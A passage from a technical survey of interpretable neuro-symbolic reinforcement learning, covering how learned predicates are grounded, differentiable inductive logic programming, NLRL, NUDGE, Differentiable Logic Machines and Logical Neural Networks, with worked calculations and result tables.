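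### From classification to policies

Baugh and colleagues tested disentanglement only on classification. Of their networks, the car and forest-cover ones are the most similar to the policies, because both are neural DNF-MT models. The car network receives true-or-false inputs directly, as the blackjack actor does, and disentanglement reduced its loss from 0.122 to 0.027. The forest-cover network has an encoder in front of it, like the Door Corridor actor, and disentanglement didn't help.

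An F1 score is also weak evidence of how well an agent would perform with the translated rules. A classifier's mistake on one input affects only that example, but an agent that gets one observation wrong may fail the whole episode, as in the 11-cell corridor. An error on an observation that the agent never meets, however, doesn't affect its return. A test on policies would have to run the disentangled program in the environment and compare its return with that of the trained actor.

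## Learning predicates from raw observations

In the corridors and in blackjack, the designers gave every atom its meaning by connecting each input to a known fact, such as the cell number. In the following program, nobody chose the atoms:

```
action(turn_right) :- a_5, a_8.
action(forward) :- a_2.
action(toggle) :- a_3.
```

The logic is about as simple as that of the two-rule corridor program, but a reader can't tell when this agent goes forward without knowing what `a_2` stands for. If an unexplained network produces the atoms, part of the policy remains a black box, however short the rules are. The link between a symbol and what it stands for is called its grounding, and finding or checking that link is the grounding problem.

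### The Door Corridor task

Baugh and colleagues extracted these three rules from an actor trained on Door Corridor, where the agent has to open three doors one after another to reach the goal. The agent can turn left, turn right, move forward or toggle, which opens or closes a door directly in front of it. Every step has a reward of −1, and an episode ends after 270 steps if the agent hasn't finished. In the shortest solution, which takes eight steps, the agent turns right, toggles and moves forward at each of the three doors, then moves forward once more.

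The agent sees a 3×3 block of cells, which includes its own cell and those one and two steps ahead. Each cell has two numbers. The first encodes the cell's content (0 for unseen, 1 for empty, 2 for a wall, 3 for a door, 4 for the agent, 5 for the goal), and the second is 1 for a closed door and 0 for most other things. This format allows 12⁹ (about five billion) observations, but an agent on the shortest route meets at most eight of them.

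The designers used a trainable encoder to show that the actor can learn its atoms and its rules at the same time. They could have written the atoms by hand, as they did for blackjack. That would have taken 63 inputs, one for each combination of cell and code and one per cell for "closed".

### The encoder

The encoder's first layer is a convolution that applies the same calculation to each of the nine cells separately, turning the cell's two numbers into four features. The second layer computes 16 weighted sums of the resulting 36 features and applies tanh to each. These 16 values are the invented predicates, which are the inputs to both the actor and the critic.

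A cell needs several features because the content codes are arbitrary. A single tanh can separate high codes from low ones, but a door has code 3, between a wall and the agent. To single out doors, the encoder has to combine two features, for example

$$\tanh(10(c-2.5)) - \tanh(10(c-3.5)),$$

which is about 2 if the code c is 3 and about 0 for every other code.

The encoder's 16 outputs are trained without labels. PPO's gradient passes through the actor and the critic into the encoder, so each output comes to represent whatever helps to choose actions or predict returns. With the listed coefficient, the predicate loss hardly pushes the outputs towards 1 or −1, so some may well stay in between.

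The translation then rounds each of the encoder's outputs to 1 or −1 according to its sign, which can change the AND nodes' outputs considerably. One node in the failed Door Corridor run computes tanh(0.56x₁₃), where x₁₃ is an encoder output. If x₁₃ were 0.2, rounding it to 1 would raise the node's output from 0.11 to 0.51.

The encoder has 604 weights and biases, compared with 240 weights in the actor before pruning, so the rules don't explain the larger part of the agent.

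### Definitions in terms of cells

To explain the encoder's outputs, Baugh and colleagues look for a definition of each invented predicate that the rules use. For the program above they give

```
a_2 :- top_right_corner_wall.
a_3 :- one_step_ahead_closed_door.
a_5 :- not curr_location_open_door,
       not one_step_ahead_closed_door.
a_8 :- two_step_ahead_unseen.
```

With these, a reader can follow the agent through the corridor. The table assumes that walls and closed doors hide the cells behind them.

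| Situation | a_2 | a_3 | a_5 | a_8 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, facing a wall | false | false | true | true | turn right |
| At the start, closed door ahead | false | true | false | true | toggle |
| At the start, open door ahead | true | false | true | false | forward |
| In a doorway, closed door ahead | false | true | false | true | toggle |
| In a doorway, way ahead open | true | false | false | false | forward |

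The rule for "toggle" is what a person would write. The rule for "forward" is odd because it depends on a wall in the far right corner of the view, which has no obvious connection to walking. It works because the agent can see that corner only when nothing blocks the way, so the agent uses the wall as a stand-in for "the way is clear". Readers can learn this from the definition of `a_2`, but not from its name. In a room with no wall in that corner, an agent following the same rule would not walk through an open door.

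An ASP solver finds the definitions by searching for an optimal answer set. For each observation, the solver receives facts about the cells and the rounded truth value of the invented predicate. It then chooses which facts or negated facts to include in the definition, using as few as possible while reproducing every truth value. For `a_3`, one fact is enough.

In their later paper on disentangling, Baugh and colleagues acknowledge that this optimisation doesn't guarantee a solution. Some definition always exists in principle, because the encoder always gives the same output for the same observation, and one could list all the observations that make the predicate true. So if the search fails, either no definition has the required form or the solver ran out of time.

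Predicates with no short definition are easy to construct. A weighted sum can represent "at least five of the nine cells are walls" with nine equal weights. Expressing it as rules over cells takes one rule for every group of five cells, or 126 rules with five conditions each. A search limited to single ANDs would therefore not find a definition for it.

Even when the search succeeds, other definitions may also fit. Baugh and colleagues call their definitions a "possible set". If the corridor has walls on both sides, `top_left_corner_wall` probably fits `a_2` just as well as the right corner does. The two definitions would give different results in a corridor with an opening on one side, and only the encoder's output there could show which is more accurate.

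The agent doesn't use the definitions. When Baugh and colleagues test an extracted program, they pass each observation through the encoder, add the true predicates to the program as facts, and let the solver derive the action. Good results therefore show that the rules work with the encoder, but not that the definitions describe the encoder correctly. The definitions are an explanation added afterwards and have the weakness Rudin described.

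### Learned thresholds

The paper on disentangling also proposes atoms that need no such search. For an input x that is a real number, such as a blood value or a distance, the network learns a threshold t and computes

$$p = \tanh\left(\frac{x-t}{T}\right).$$

The temperature T lies between 0.1 and 1 and falls during training. At any temperature, p is positive exactly when x is greater than t, so the atom always means "x is greater than t". Each feature can have several thresholds.

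Suppose an agent has a distance sensor and has learned a threshold of 0.5 metres:

| Reading | p at T = 1 | p at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | −0.20 | −0.96 |
| 0.52 m | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 m | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| 1.50 m | 0.76 | 1.00 |

Lowering the temperature moves most values towards 1 or −1, so rounding them later has little effect. Readings close to the threshold are an exception. At T = 0.1, any reading within about 0.15 metres of the threshold still gives a value between −0.9 and 0.9.

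Training starts at a higher temperature so that the threshold can move. The slope of p with respect to t has size (1 − p²)/T. For the reading of 1.5 metres, this is 0.42 at T = 1 but less than a ten-millionth at T = 0.1. If training started at T = 0.1, only readings near the initial threshold would noticeably affect it.

Two thresholds can describe an interval. With a second one at 0.2 metres, the condition "between 0.2 and 0.5 metres" becomes

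```
above_0_2, not above_0_5
```

Baugh and colleagues used learned thresholds on the breast cancer and diabetes data. Their trained networks' F1 scores were only 0.007 and 0.014 below those of an MLP, so restricting them to thresholds and logical nodes lowered their performance very little on these datasets. They haven't tested the method on a policy.

Thresholds suit inputs where each number means something by itself and its size matters. They are awkward for arbitrary codes. In Door Corridor, "content code greater than 2.5" means "a door, the agent or the goal", so isolating doors takes a second threshold at 3.5. Thresholds are nearly useless for camera images, because the brightness of one pixel is rarely enough to identify what is in the picture.

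Predicates that test a single input against a threshold can't compare two inputs directly. For example, suppose a rule should hold when x is greater than y, and both are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With nine evenly spaced thresholds on each input, nine rules of the form "x is above this value and y is not" approximate the diagonal boundary by a staircase and give the wrong answer in 5% of cases. A designer who knows that the difference matters can supply x − y as an extra input, and then one threshold is enough.

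Features with a very small range have to be rescaled first. If a feature varies only between 0 and 0.01, and its threshold lies in the same range, the value of its atom stays within about 0.1 of 0 even at the lowest temperature.

For the forest-cover data, Baugh and colleagues used an MLP to produce the atoms, so it is again hard to say what the atoms mean.

### Detectors and vision models

Atoms can also come from a separate vision system. NUDGE, which learns weighted rules for simple video games, turns a list of the objects in an image into atoms, each with a degree of truth. In one example, `type(obj1,agent)` has a value of 0.98 and `closeby(obj1,obj2)` a value of 0.04. People define these predicates before training, so the intended meaning of `closeby` is clear and the grounding problem appears solved.

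This has two drawbacks. First, if the designer didn't think of a predicate, no rule can use it, however important it is for the game. Second, as Baugh and colleagues point out, NUDGE depends on pre-trained components to extract the predicates. If the detector often misses small enemies, a low score in the game doesn't correct it. By contrast, reward shapes the atoms of the encoder in Door Corridor, but nobody knows in advance what they will mean.

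*End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations* (2024) combines the two approaches. It trains a small vision module to imitate a large pre-trained vision model, then keeps adjusting the module while the policy learns from reward. The policy's inputs therefore start out as object descriptions that people can recognise, but can still adapt to the task. The system was tested on nine Atari games, and GPT-4 explained its policies in ordinary language.

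The adjustment may shift an object's estimated position slightly to the left if that earns more reward, and the number then no longer gives the object's position. A reader who trusts the original label would misread the policy. Text written by a language model doesn't remove this risk, because the model explains the symbols it receives and may assume their labels are correct.

### Label leakage and cluster collapse

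How much a system has learned from raw data depends on where its symbols came from. In *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs*, Gao, Inoue and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier rule learners for what they call explicit label leakage. Typically, a network trained on labelled objects converts the raw input into symbols, and the rule learner works with these. Because the labels supply the concepts, accurate rules are no evidence that the system could have found those concepts itself. The rules also can't include anything that nobody labelled, even if it is important.

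Their own system, NeurRL, uses clustering instead of object labels. It cuts a sequence, such as a heart recording, into short overlapping pieces. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and reconstruct it, summarises each piece as a short list of numbers, and the system groups pieces with similar summaries into clusters. Each cluster becomes a predicate. A rule might read

```
target :- pattern_1(X), region_0(X).
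```

which means that a sequence belongs to the target class if some piece X matches pattern 1 and begins in the first region of the sequence. Only the class of the whole sequence has a label. `pattern_1` has no more of a name than `a_2` does, but one can look at the pieces in the cluster and see, for instance, whether their values are high or rising.

Clustering can also fail through cluster collapse, which Gao and colleagues describe as very different pieces ending up in the same cluster. Suppose an agent's clustering gives closed doors and walls the same symbol. The rule "toggle if this symbol is ahead" would then make the agent try to toggle walls as well as doors, and no other rule based on that symbol alone could do better, because the symbol doesn't distinguish the two.

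NeurRL trains the clusters and the rules together so that the rule learner's gradient can split such clusters. This should help when the confusion makes predictions worse during training. If two things always call for the same answer in the training data, that gradient does not separate them, and the confusion appears only when the system meets a case where they call for different answers. NeurRL is a classifier, but the same reasoning applies to an encoder trained by reward.

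Label leakage undermines the claim that a program learned its concepts from raw data. But for an operator who already has a reliable detector, the labels help, because they fix what the atoms mean before anyone reads the rules.

### A correct rule with a wrong predicate

The proof that a thresholded network agrees with its program starts from the atoms' truth values and doesn't cover how the encoder produced them. If the encoder gives an atom the wrong truth value, correct rules can still produce the wrong action or no action.

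The Door Corridor program shows three ways this can happen:

- The agent faces a closed door, but `a_3` is false. If the other atoms are right, no rule applies, and the program gives no action.
- The door is open, but `a_3` is still true. Both "forward" and "toggle" are then true. If the controller settled the tie by toggling, the agent would close the door, open it again and continue until the step limit, for a return of −270 instead of −8.
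- The agent stands in a doorway, and the encoder mistakes the next closed door for an open one, so `a_2` is true and `a_3`, `a_5` and `a_8` are false. The program gives exactly one action, "forward". The agent walks into the closed door, sees the same view again and repeats the mistake.

The first two errors are easy to detect automatically, because the program should always give exactly one action. The third looks like normal operation, and someone reading the rules would find nothing wrong, since going forward is correct when the way is clear.

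Negation makes missed detections more dangerous, because a rule such as `action(forward) :- not obstacle_ahead.` applies whenever the vision system fails to detect an obstacle. Long rules are also more prone to errors. If a rule has ten atoms, each is right 98% of the time, and their errors are independent, all ten are right only 82% of the time.

Finding such errors requires testing the predicates themselves. For Door Corridor, one could run the encoder and the cell definitions on the same observations, including some the agent didn't encounter in training, and count how often they disagree. Predicates for camera images usually have no such definitions, so people would have to label a sample of images by hand.

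## Policies made of weighted first-order rules

A neural DNF-MT has one input per atom, and each atom is about something fixed, such as cell 5 or the cell straight ahead. This works for a corridor, but a network trained on a table with four blocks has no input for a fifth block added later. Other systems avoid this problem by learning rules with variables. They attach trainable weights to many candidate rules, or to parts of rules, and use gradients to find the ones that earn reward.

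### What variables add

Suppose an agent has to take a tower apart and put every block on the floor. Let `on(X, Y)` mean that block X sits on Y, and let `top(X)` mean that X is the top block of its column. As with the earlier `move` rule, one line serves for any number of blocks:

```
move(X, F) :- isFloor(F), top(X), on(X, Z), on(Z, W).
```

Block X may go to the floor if it is a top block and the thing under it, Z, is on something. The last condition excludes blocks already on the floor.

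Applying the rule takes more work as the number of objects grows. Z and W occur only in the body, so the rule holds if any choice of objects for them makes the body true. With five objects (four blocks and the floor), there are 25 choices to check for each possible move, and with 51 objects there are 2,601.

### Differentiable inductive logic programming

Inductive logic programming (ILP) constructs logic programs from examples. The learner receives background facts, positive examples that the program must derive, and negative examples that it must not derive. Given which number follows which, and a list of some even and odd numbers, it might find

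```
even(X) :- zero(X).
even(X) :- even(Y), succ2(Y, X).
succ2(X, Y) :- succ(X, Z), succ(Z, Y).
```

The second rule is recursive because `even` appears in its own definition. The learner invented the auxiliary predicate `succ2`, meaning "two more than", which keeps the other rules short.

Traditional ILP systems require a program that fits every example, so a single wrong label can stop them from finding the intended rules. *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (Evans and Grefenstette, 2017) replaced the exact search with gradient descent. Its method, differentiable ILP, starts from templates that set how many extra variables a rule may have and whether its body may use auxiliary predicates. The system then generates every rule that matches a template. To keep the list manageable, each body has exactly two atoms, no predicate takes more than two arguments, and rules cannot use negation.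 Two rules define each predicate.

The trainable weights belong to pairs of candidate rules. Let *a* be the list of truth values, between 0 and 1, of all atoms without variables. Let c_jk(a) be the truth values that would follow in one step if candidates j and k were the two rules for a predicate. Each step of deduction computes

$$w^*_{jk} = \frac{e^{w_{jk}}}{\sum_{j',k'} e^{w_{j'k'}}}, \qquad b = \sum_{j,k} w^*_{jk}\, c_{jk}(a), \qquad a_{\text{new}} = a + b - ab.$$

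The first formula is a softmax over all pairs. The second averages the pairs' conclusions, and the third combines that average with the system's earlier conclusions.

Suppose only two pairs are possible, with weights of 2 and 0, so the softmax gives 0.88 and 0.12. If the first pair gives `even(4)` a truth value of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.2, the average is 0.82. If the value was 0.5 before this step, it is now 0.5 + 0.82 − 0.41 = 0.91. The system repeats the step a fixed number of times, compares the final values with the labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Evans and Grefenstette first combined the old and new values by taking the larger one, but found that this hindered the gradient.

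Evans and Grefenstette report reasonable performance with up to 20% of the training labels wrong. The main limitation is memory. If two templates each produce 400 candidate rules, there are 160,000 pairs, and each pair needs a weight and its own set of conclusions. Weighting each rule separately would require only 800 weights, but they found this much less effective.

### Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning

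In *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang and Luo (2019) trained a system of this kind with reward instead of labels. A hand-written encoder turns the state into atoms, and the system performs several steps of deduction. A decoder then turns the truth values of atoms such as `move(a, b)` into action probabilities, and a policy-gradient method adjusts the rule weights.

The deduction step is

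$$g(e) = e_0 + \bigoplus_n \sum_j w_{n,j}\, h_{n,j}(e), \qquad x \oplus y = x + y - xy.$$

Here e holds the current truth values, e₀ holds the facts about the state, and h_{n,j}(e) is what follows in one step from candidate j for rule n. The weights for each rule n come from a softmax, so they sum to 1. The ⊕ operation combines rules that reach the same conclusion, so two rules that each give it a value of 0.5 together give 0.75.

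This formula puts weights on single rules, whereas differentiable ILP puts them on pairs of rules. In Jiang and Luo's stacking task, the body of a `move(X, Y)` rule can use three binary predicates, four unary ones and one extra variable. Without recursive rules, there are 382 ways to choose two different atoms so that both X and Y occur. Weighting the candidates for two rules separately takes 764 weights, while weighting every pair would take 145,924. All their experiments used less than 10 GB of memory, and weighting single rules was good enough for their tasks despite the earlier negative result.

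The decoder takes the truth value v_a of each action and their sum σ, and computes

$$p(a) = \begin{cases} v_a/\sigma & \text{if } \sigma \ge 1,\\[2pt] v_a + (1-\sigma)/|A| & \text{if } \sigma < 1, \end{cases}$$

where |A| is the number of actions. If three actions have values of 0.6, 0.1 and 0, the sum is 0.7. The missing 0.3 is split evenly, so each action gets another 0.1, and the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

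Dividing by the sum in every case would seem simpler. This is what each method does to three sets of values:

| Truth values | Plain normalisation | Jiang and Luo's decoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.1, 0 | 0.86, 0.14, 0 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 |
| 0.06, 0.01, 0 | 0.86, 0.14, 0 | 0.37, 0.32, 0.31 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

With plain normalisation, the first two rows are the same policy. An agent can therefore act well even when the correct rule has only a few percent of the weight and hundreds of other rules share the rest, so a reader has no clear rule to extract. Jiang and Luo found that training did produce "tricky policies" of this sort. Their decoder makes the agent act almost at random when truth values are low, so the agent can exploit what it has learned only if training pushes the weights of the right rules towards 1.

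The neural DNF-MT has a similar problem because raw outputs of 5 and 3 give the same policy as 1 and −1. Baugh and colleagues address it with the agreement loss. In policies made of weighted first-order rules, the decoder itself creates pressure against the problem, but only while the values sum to less than 1.

### Block stacking and cliff-walking

Jiang and Luo tested the method on three tasks with four blocks: unstacking a column, stacking loose blocks into a column, and putting one particular block on another. The agent loses 0.02 per move and receives 1 at the end. In a fourth task, the agent crosses a 5×5 grid without falling off a cliff, which carries a penalty of 1. Jiang and Luo also trained an MLP on the same tasks, then tested both agents, without retraining, from different starting states and in larger worlds. The table shows average returns for some of these tests.

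| Task | Test | Rules | MLP | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstack | as in training | 0.937 | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| | top two blocks swapped | 0.936 | −0.940 | 0.940 |
| | seven blocks | 0.868 | −0.980 | 0.880 |
| Stack | as in training | 0.910 | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| | two columns swapped | 0.913 | −0.980 | 0.940 |
| | seven blocks | 0.828 | −0.980 | 0.880 |
| One block on another | as in training | 0.915 | 0.920 | 0.920 |
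| | seven blocks | 0.844 | −0.980 | 0.860 |
| Cliff | as in training | 0.862 | 0.877 | 0.880 |
| | start at top right | 0.809 | −0.980 | 0.920 |
| | 7×7 grid | 0.824 | −1.122 | 0.840 |

The MLP is close to optimal on the training tasks, and the rules do slightly worse. When the tasks are changed, the rules still work in nearly every test, while the MLP fails almost all of them. A return of −0.980 means that the agent never finished.

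The comparison gives the rules an advantage, though. The MLP receives each block's position in the picture, while the rules receive only `on` and `top`, which don't record the order of the columns. Swapping two loose blocks on the floor therefore gives the rules the same atoms as in training, so they pass that test regardless of what they have learned.

The MLP also saw very little variety in training, since each training task has a single start. In another version of the cliff task, wind pushes the agent downwards 10% of the time, which takes it to more parts of the grid. In this version, the MLP beat the rules on all three changed starts, for example by 0.919 to 0.834 from the top right. It still failed on larger grids, scoring −1.161 on the 7×7 grid compared with 0.506 for the rules. The rules' advantage on new starts may therefore come mostly from the MLP's narrow training, but their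 advantage on larger grids is harder to explain this way.

These are the rules for stacking, with their weights:

```
0.964: pred1(X, Y) :- on(X, Z), top(Y).
0.970: pred2(X)    :- on(X, Y), isFloor(Y).
0.960: pred3(X)    :- on(X, Y), pred1(Y, X).
0.923: pred4(X, Y) :- pred2(X), pred1(Y, X).
0.903: move(X, Y)  :- pred3(Y), pred4(X, Y).
```

`pred1` joins two unrelated facts and has no natural meaning. `pred3(X)` means X is on top of a column at least two blocks high, and `pred4(X, Y)` means X stands alone on the floor and Y is some block. The policy is therefore to put a lone block on top of a column of two or more blocks.

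Jiang and Luo point out that when all the blocks are on the floor, no rule applies and the agent moves at random. Every training episode starts in this state. The weights allow a rough check of how this flaw affects the return. Of the 25 possible moves, 12 put one block on another, so the first useful move takes about 2.1 attempts. Two good moves are then available, and their values add up to more than 1, so the agent nearly always makes one of them. The last step has only one good move. If the system multiplies the truth values in a rule's body, as systems of this kind usually do, the weights along the chain reduce that move's value to about 0.72, and the agent needs about 1.4 attempts. Even weights of 0.9 leave considerable randomness when several are multiplied together. The total is about 4.5 moves, which gives a return of 0.91, the same as the measured value.

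### NUDGE

Generating every rule that fits a template becomes impractical when there are many predicates, so NUDGE first uses a neural agent trained on the task to select a short list of rules. *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) tests NUDGE mainly on three small games. In GetOut, the agent must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding an enemy.

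The search starts with a very general rule for each action, such as "jump if there is an agent and an enemy". It makes new versions by adding one atom at a time, for example `closeby(O1, O2)`, and scores each version R on recorded states:

$$\text{score}(R) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_s \pi_{\text{neural}}(s)\cdot\pi_R(s).$$

The dot multiplies the two policies' probabilities for each action and adds up the results. If two actions are available, and the neural agent jumps with probability 0.9 while the rule alone would jump with probability 0.7, the state contributes 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. If the neural agent jumps with probability 0.1 instead, the state contributes 0.34. Dividing by N, which measures how often the rule's conditions hold, keeps a very general rule from scoring highest just because it applies everywhere. As printed, the formula would also give an enormous score to a rule whose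 conditions almost never hold. The search keeps the k best rules, adds another atom to each, and repeats.

Actor-critic training then weights the selected rules. The policy has a fixed number of slots, each with a softmax over all the candidate rules. For GetOut, the policy had ten candidate rules and five slots. Training updates the actor's weights in proportion to the one-step advantage described earlier, using value estimates from a neural critic.

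On the original games, Delfosse and colleagues report that NUDGE got higher returns than neural PPO on 3Fishes, varied less between runs on GetOut and learned faster on Loot. NUDGE needed 800,000 steps on Loot, compared with 5 million for neural PPO, but this comparison leaves out the training of the PPO agent that NUDGE's rule search relies on.

They also changed the games. In the first three rows below, the agents had trained only on the original version:

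| Game | Random agent | Neural PPO | NUDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3Fishes, colour matters instead of size | −0.64 | −0.37 | 3.26 |
| GetOut, five enemies and a larger world | −22.5 | −20.88 | 3.60 |
| Loot, new chest colours | 0.56 | 0.83 | 5.63 |
| Loot, harder version | 1.2 | 8.4 | 9.2 |

In 3Fishes, the researchers replaced the atom for "is bigger" in NUDGE's rules with one for "same colour", but could not make an equivalent edit to the PPO network. The result shows that rules are easier to edit, which is a real advantage, but not that the agent can adapt by itself. On the harder version of Loot, the difference between the two is small compared with the spread of the results, which was 3.2 for PPO and 2.0 for NUDGE. The strongest evidence is GetOut with five enemies, where nobody changed the rules and PPO did barely better than chance.

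NUDGE's rules use only predicates that people named, so they are easier to read than `pred1`. For instance:

```
0.574: jump(X) :- closeby(O1, O2), type(O1, agent), type(O2, enemy).
```

The weights are a bigger obstacle, because a reader who ignores them would misunderstand the policy. In the printed GetOut policy, the leading rules have weights between 0.29 and 0.57, so in most slots more than half the weight is on rules other than the one shown. The probability of jumping also depends on the other rules, so it is not 0.574. When Delfosse and colleagues set every weight to 1 and kept the same rules, the return on Loot fell from 5.66 to 0.51, slightly below a random agent's 0.57.

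The names can mislead too. Delfosse and colleagues labeled the actions by purpose, and one rule for 3Fishes is labeled `up_to_eat`. Its conditions are that the other fish is bigger than the agent and that one of the two is to the left of the other. In this game the agent should eat smaller fish and dodge bigger ones, so the rule doesn't match its label.

### Weights on predicates

Zimmer, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Differentiable Logic Machines*, gave up whole candidate rules and put the weights on the places inside a rule. An AND of two atoms has two places, and each has its own softmax over the p available predicates:

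$$P_{\text{new}} = \Big(\sum_i w_i P_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i w'_i P_i\Big).$$

An OR combines the two sums with the formula x + y − xy. With 100 predicates, this method needs 200 weights for each AND of two atoms, while weighting every possible pair would need 4,950. For an AND of three atoms, it needs 300 weights, while weighting every possible triple would need 161,700.

The new predicates become inputs to the next layer, so the system can build auxiliary predicates without templates. Between layers, it can also negate a predicate, swap its arguments, or remove a variable with "there is" or "for all". The designer chooses the number of layers, the number of outputs per module and the maximum number of arguments a predicate can take.

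To extract a program, the system keeps only the predicate with the highest weight in each place. This could change the policy if the weights were spread out. To prevent this, training adds random noise to the softmax, reduces the noise over time, and lowers the temperature to make the softmax sharper. On ten supervised ILP tasks, 95% of runs ended with perfect extracted rules, but only 58% did without the noise.

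The actor trains with PPO. The number of atoms depends on the number of objects, but an ordinary MLP has a fixed number of inputs, so Zimmer and colleagues used recurrent units in the critic, which can process lists of any length. The neural DNF-MT doesn't have this problem because a propositional model always has the same number of atoms.

On Jiang and Luo's block tasks the system achieved the best possible returns, averaging 0.896 over the changed versions of the third task, compared with 0.885 for Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning. After simplification by hand, the program for that task amounts to two rules:

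```
move(A, B) :- onGoal(A, B), not on(A, B), top(A).
move(A, B) :- isFloor(B), not on(A, B), top(A).
```

The agent moves blocks to the floor until it can put the right one on its target. A reader can also see that the program never checks whether the target block is free. If another block covers it, the program may keep attempting an impossible move. The tests couldn't reveal this because the block to be moved always starts at the bottom of the only column.

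Results on harder tasks varied. On sorting lists of ten items, the extracted program succeeded every time, compared with 97% for Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning, which ran out of memory on lists of 50. On finding shortest paths, the standard method produced no working program. A version that trains several networks in turn and stacks them succeeded in 72.8% of cases with ten nodes and 24.4% with 50. On a full blocks world, where the agent must copy a given arrangement, training on reward alone never produced a working program, although the same network solved the task when it didn't have to become readable.

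Zimmer and colleagues trace the failures to training on small problems first. The agent can't learn the next, larger problem if the softmaxes settle on definite choices early, but the final network is hard to turn into rules if they stay soft until the end. In the blocks world, the researchers eventually trained the network to imitate a working policy, as Baugh and colleagues did on Taxi, and extracted a program that succeeded every time.

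### Logical Neural Networks in text games

Kimura, Ono and colleagues (2021), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with First-Order Logic*, used a network whose layout is closer to the neural DNF, with a layer of ANDs followed by an OR. They built it from Logical Neural Networks, an existing framework in which each node computes a weighted logical operation. The agent explores rooms described in text and has to find a coin. A parser converts the text into 26 logical values, such as whether there is an exit to the north or whether the agent has already gone that way.

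The variables are simple. An outside database of word meanings groups words into types, and all words of one type share a network. The agent therefore learns one rule for "go x", where x can be north, south, east or west. In the policy that the researchers extracted from the medium-difficulty games, the agent in effect takes the coin if it is there, goes through a new exit other than the one it came in by, and turns back once it has visited all the exits. The designers supplied the information about visited rooms, which is a form of memory.

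The agents trained on 50 small games and played 50 new ones of various sizes. On the hard games, average rewards were as follows, with 1 as the maximum:

| Agent | After 100 epochs | After 200 | After 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network reading the text | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| MLP with the 26 logical values | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.97 |
| Logical Neural Network | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The MLP eventually performs almost as well as the logical network, so the 26 values account for most of what the text-reading agent lacks. The logical network's advantage is faster learning, probably in part because it shares one rule among all directions, while the MLP has to learn the rule separately for each. Kimura and colleagues trained the logical network with a method based on deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. The resulting policy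 is deterministic, whereas the neural DNF-MT can express mixed policies in ProbLog.

### Templates and open search

All of these systems need people to supply predicates or a way of producing them. They differ in how much else people decide, and in what remains to be read at the end:

| System | Structure people supply | What the rules can express | Memory | Numbers left in the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
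| Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning | Templates, two atoms per body | Variables and auxiliary predicates, no negation | A weight for every rule that fits a template | Rule weights, often above 0.9 |
| NUDGE | How often each predicate may appear, and a trained neural agent | Variables, only named predicates | Weights for a short list of rules | Rule weights, many below 0.6 |
| Differentiable Logic Machines | Number and size of layers | Variables, negation, "for all" | Few weights, but large tables of truth values | None in the extracted rules |
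| Logical Neural Networks (text games) | 26 logical values and word types | One variable per rule, negation | No figures reported | Connection weights, of which readers keep the largest |
| Neural DNF-MT | Number of AND nodes | Negation, no variables | One weight per atom and AND node | None in ASP, action probabilities in ProbLog |

A template reduces the search and keeps the rules in a familiar form, but the system can't learn a rule that doesn't fit the template. Jiang and Luo used the same templates for auxiliary predicates in every task, but chose the action templates separately for different tasks by exhaustive search. They also supplied `top` because rules without negation can't define it from `on`. The set-up therefore included some knowledge of the solution.

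NUDGE's guided search can miss rules as well. In the earlier example, an agent goes left when exactly one of two lamps is on. If each lamp is on half the time, independently of the other, knowing that lamp 1 is on doesn't help predict the agent's action. A search that adds one atom at a time and keeps only the best few candidate rules may discard "lamp 1 is on" before it tries adding "lamp 2 is off".

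An open search avoids these restrictions but makes learning by gradient descent harder. Zimmer and colleagues also tested dNL-ILP, an earlier system by Payani and Fekri with one layer of ANDs and one of ORs, like a neural DNF with variables. On six of the ten ILP tasks, it never reached a perfect score in training, while Differentiable Logic Machines did so in at least 70% of runs on every task. Zimmer and colleagues attribute this to the very general form of dNL-ILP's rules, though they also chose its settings. Cingillioglu and Russo got much better results using a neural DNF with variables on their graph puzzles, which needed no auxiliary predicates. An open search may therefore work well for long rules applied in one step but badly for chains of definitions.

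A policy with fewer weights can still use a lot of memory. Differentiable Logic Machines store a truth value for every combination of objects, so a predicate with three arguments needs 1,000 values for ten objects and 125,000 for 50. In a test on family trees, memory use rose from 2 MB with ten people to about 1 GB with 100. Baugh and colleagues' blackjack actor has only 2,944 connections before pruning, but it works only with one fixed list of inputs.

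The more recent *ANDRE* (Sharifi, Wei and Fallah, 2026) continues towards open search by replacing templates with attention, a trainable way of selecting among inputs. Its AND approximates the smallest truth value among its conditions instead of multiplying the values. This matters for long rules because ten conditions that each have a value of 0.9 give 0.35 when multiplied, but their minimum is 0.9. Sharifi and colleagues report that the system recovers correct rules more reliably than earlier differentiable methods when some labels are wrong.

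They tested it on ILP benchmarks, large databases of facts and artificial data, where every example has a label. The recent advances by Gao and colleagues on raw sequences and by Baugh and colleagues on disentangling also concern classification. An agent in the shortest-path task gets far less information, because it is rewarded only after solving the whole problem. The newer methods have not yet been shown to learn readable first-order policies in that setting, where Differentiable Logic Machines had trouble.

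## Combining rules with a black-box policy

An ordinary network can often learn from reward where a readable one fails, so some methods let the ordinary network solve the task and bring in rules separately. The rules can copy or describe the trained network, share control with it, or guide its training and then be discarded. Depending on the method, a reader can inspect all, some or none of the policy that finally acts.

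### Copying an MLP on Taxi

Taxi is the only task on which Baugh and colleagues could not train a neural DNF-MT with PPO. The agent drives a taxi on a 5×5 grid, picks up a passenger at one of four marked squares and drops them off at a hotel on another. The reward is −1 for each step, −10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off, and +20 for a delivery. The episode stops after 200 steps.

With the wrong PPO settings, agents of both kinds learned never to pick anyone up and drove around until the time limit, for a return of −200. They learned this because picking up is legal in only one of the 25 cells, so an agent that acts at random is penalized for almost every attempt long before its first delivery.

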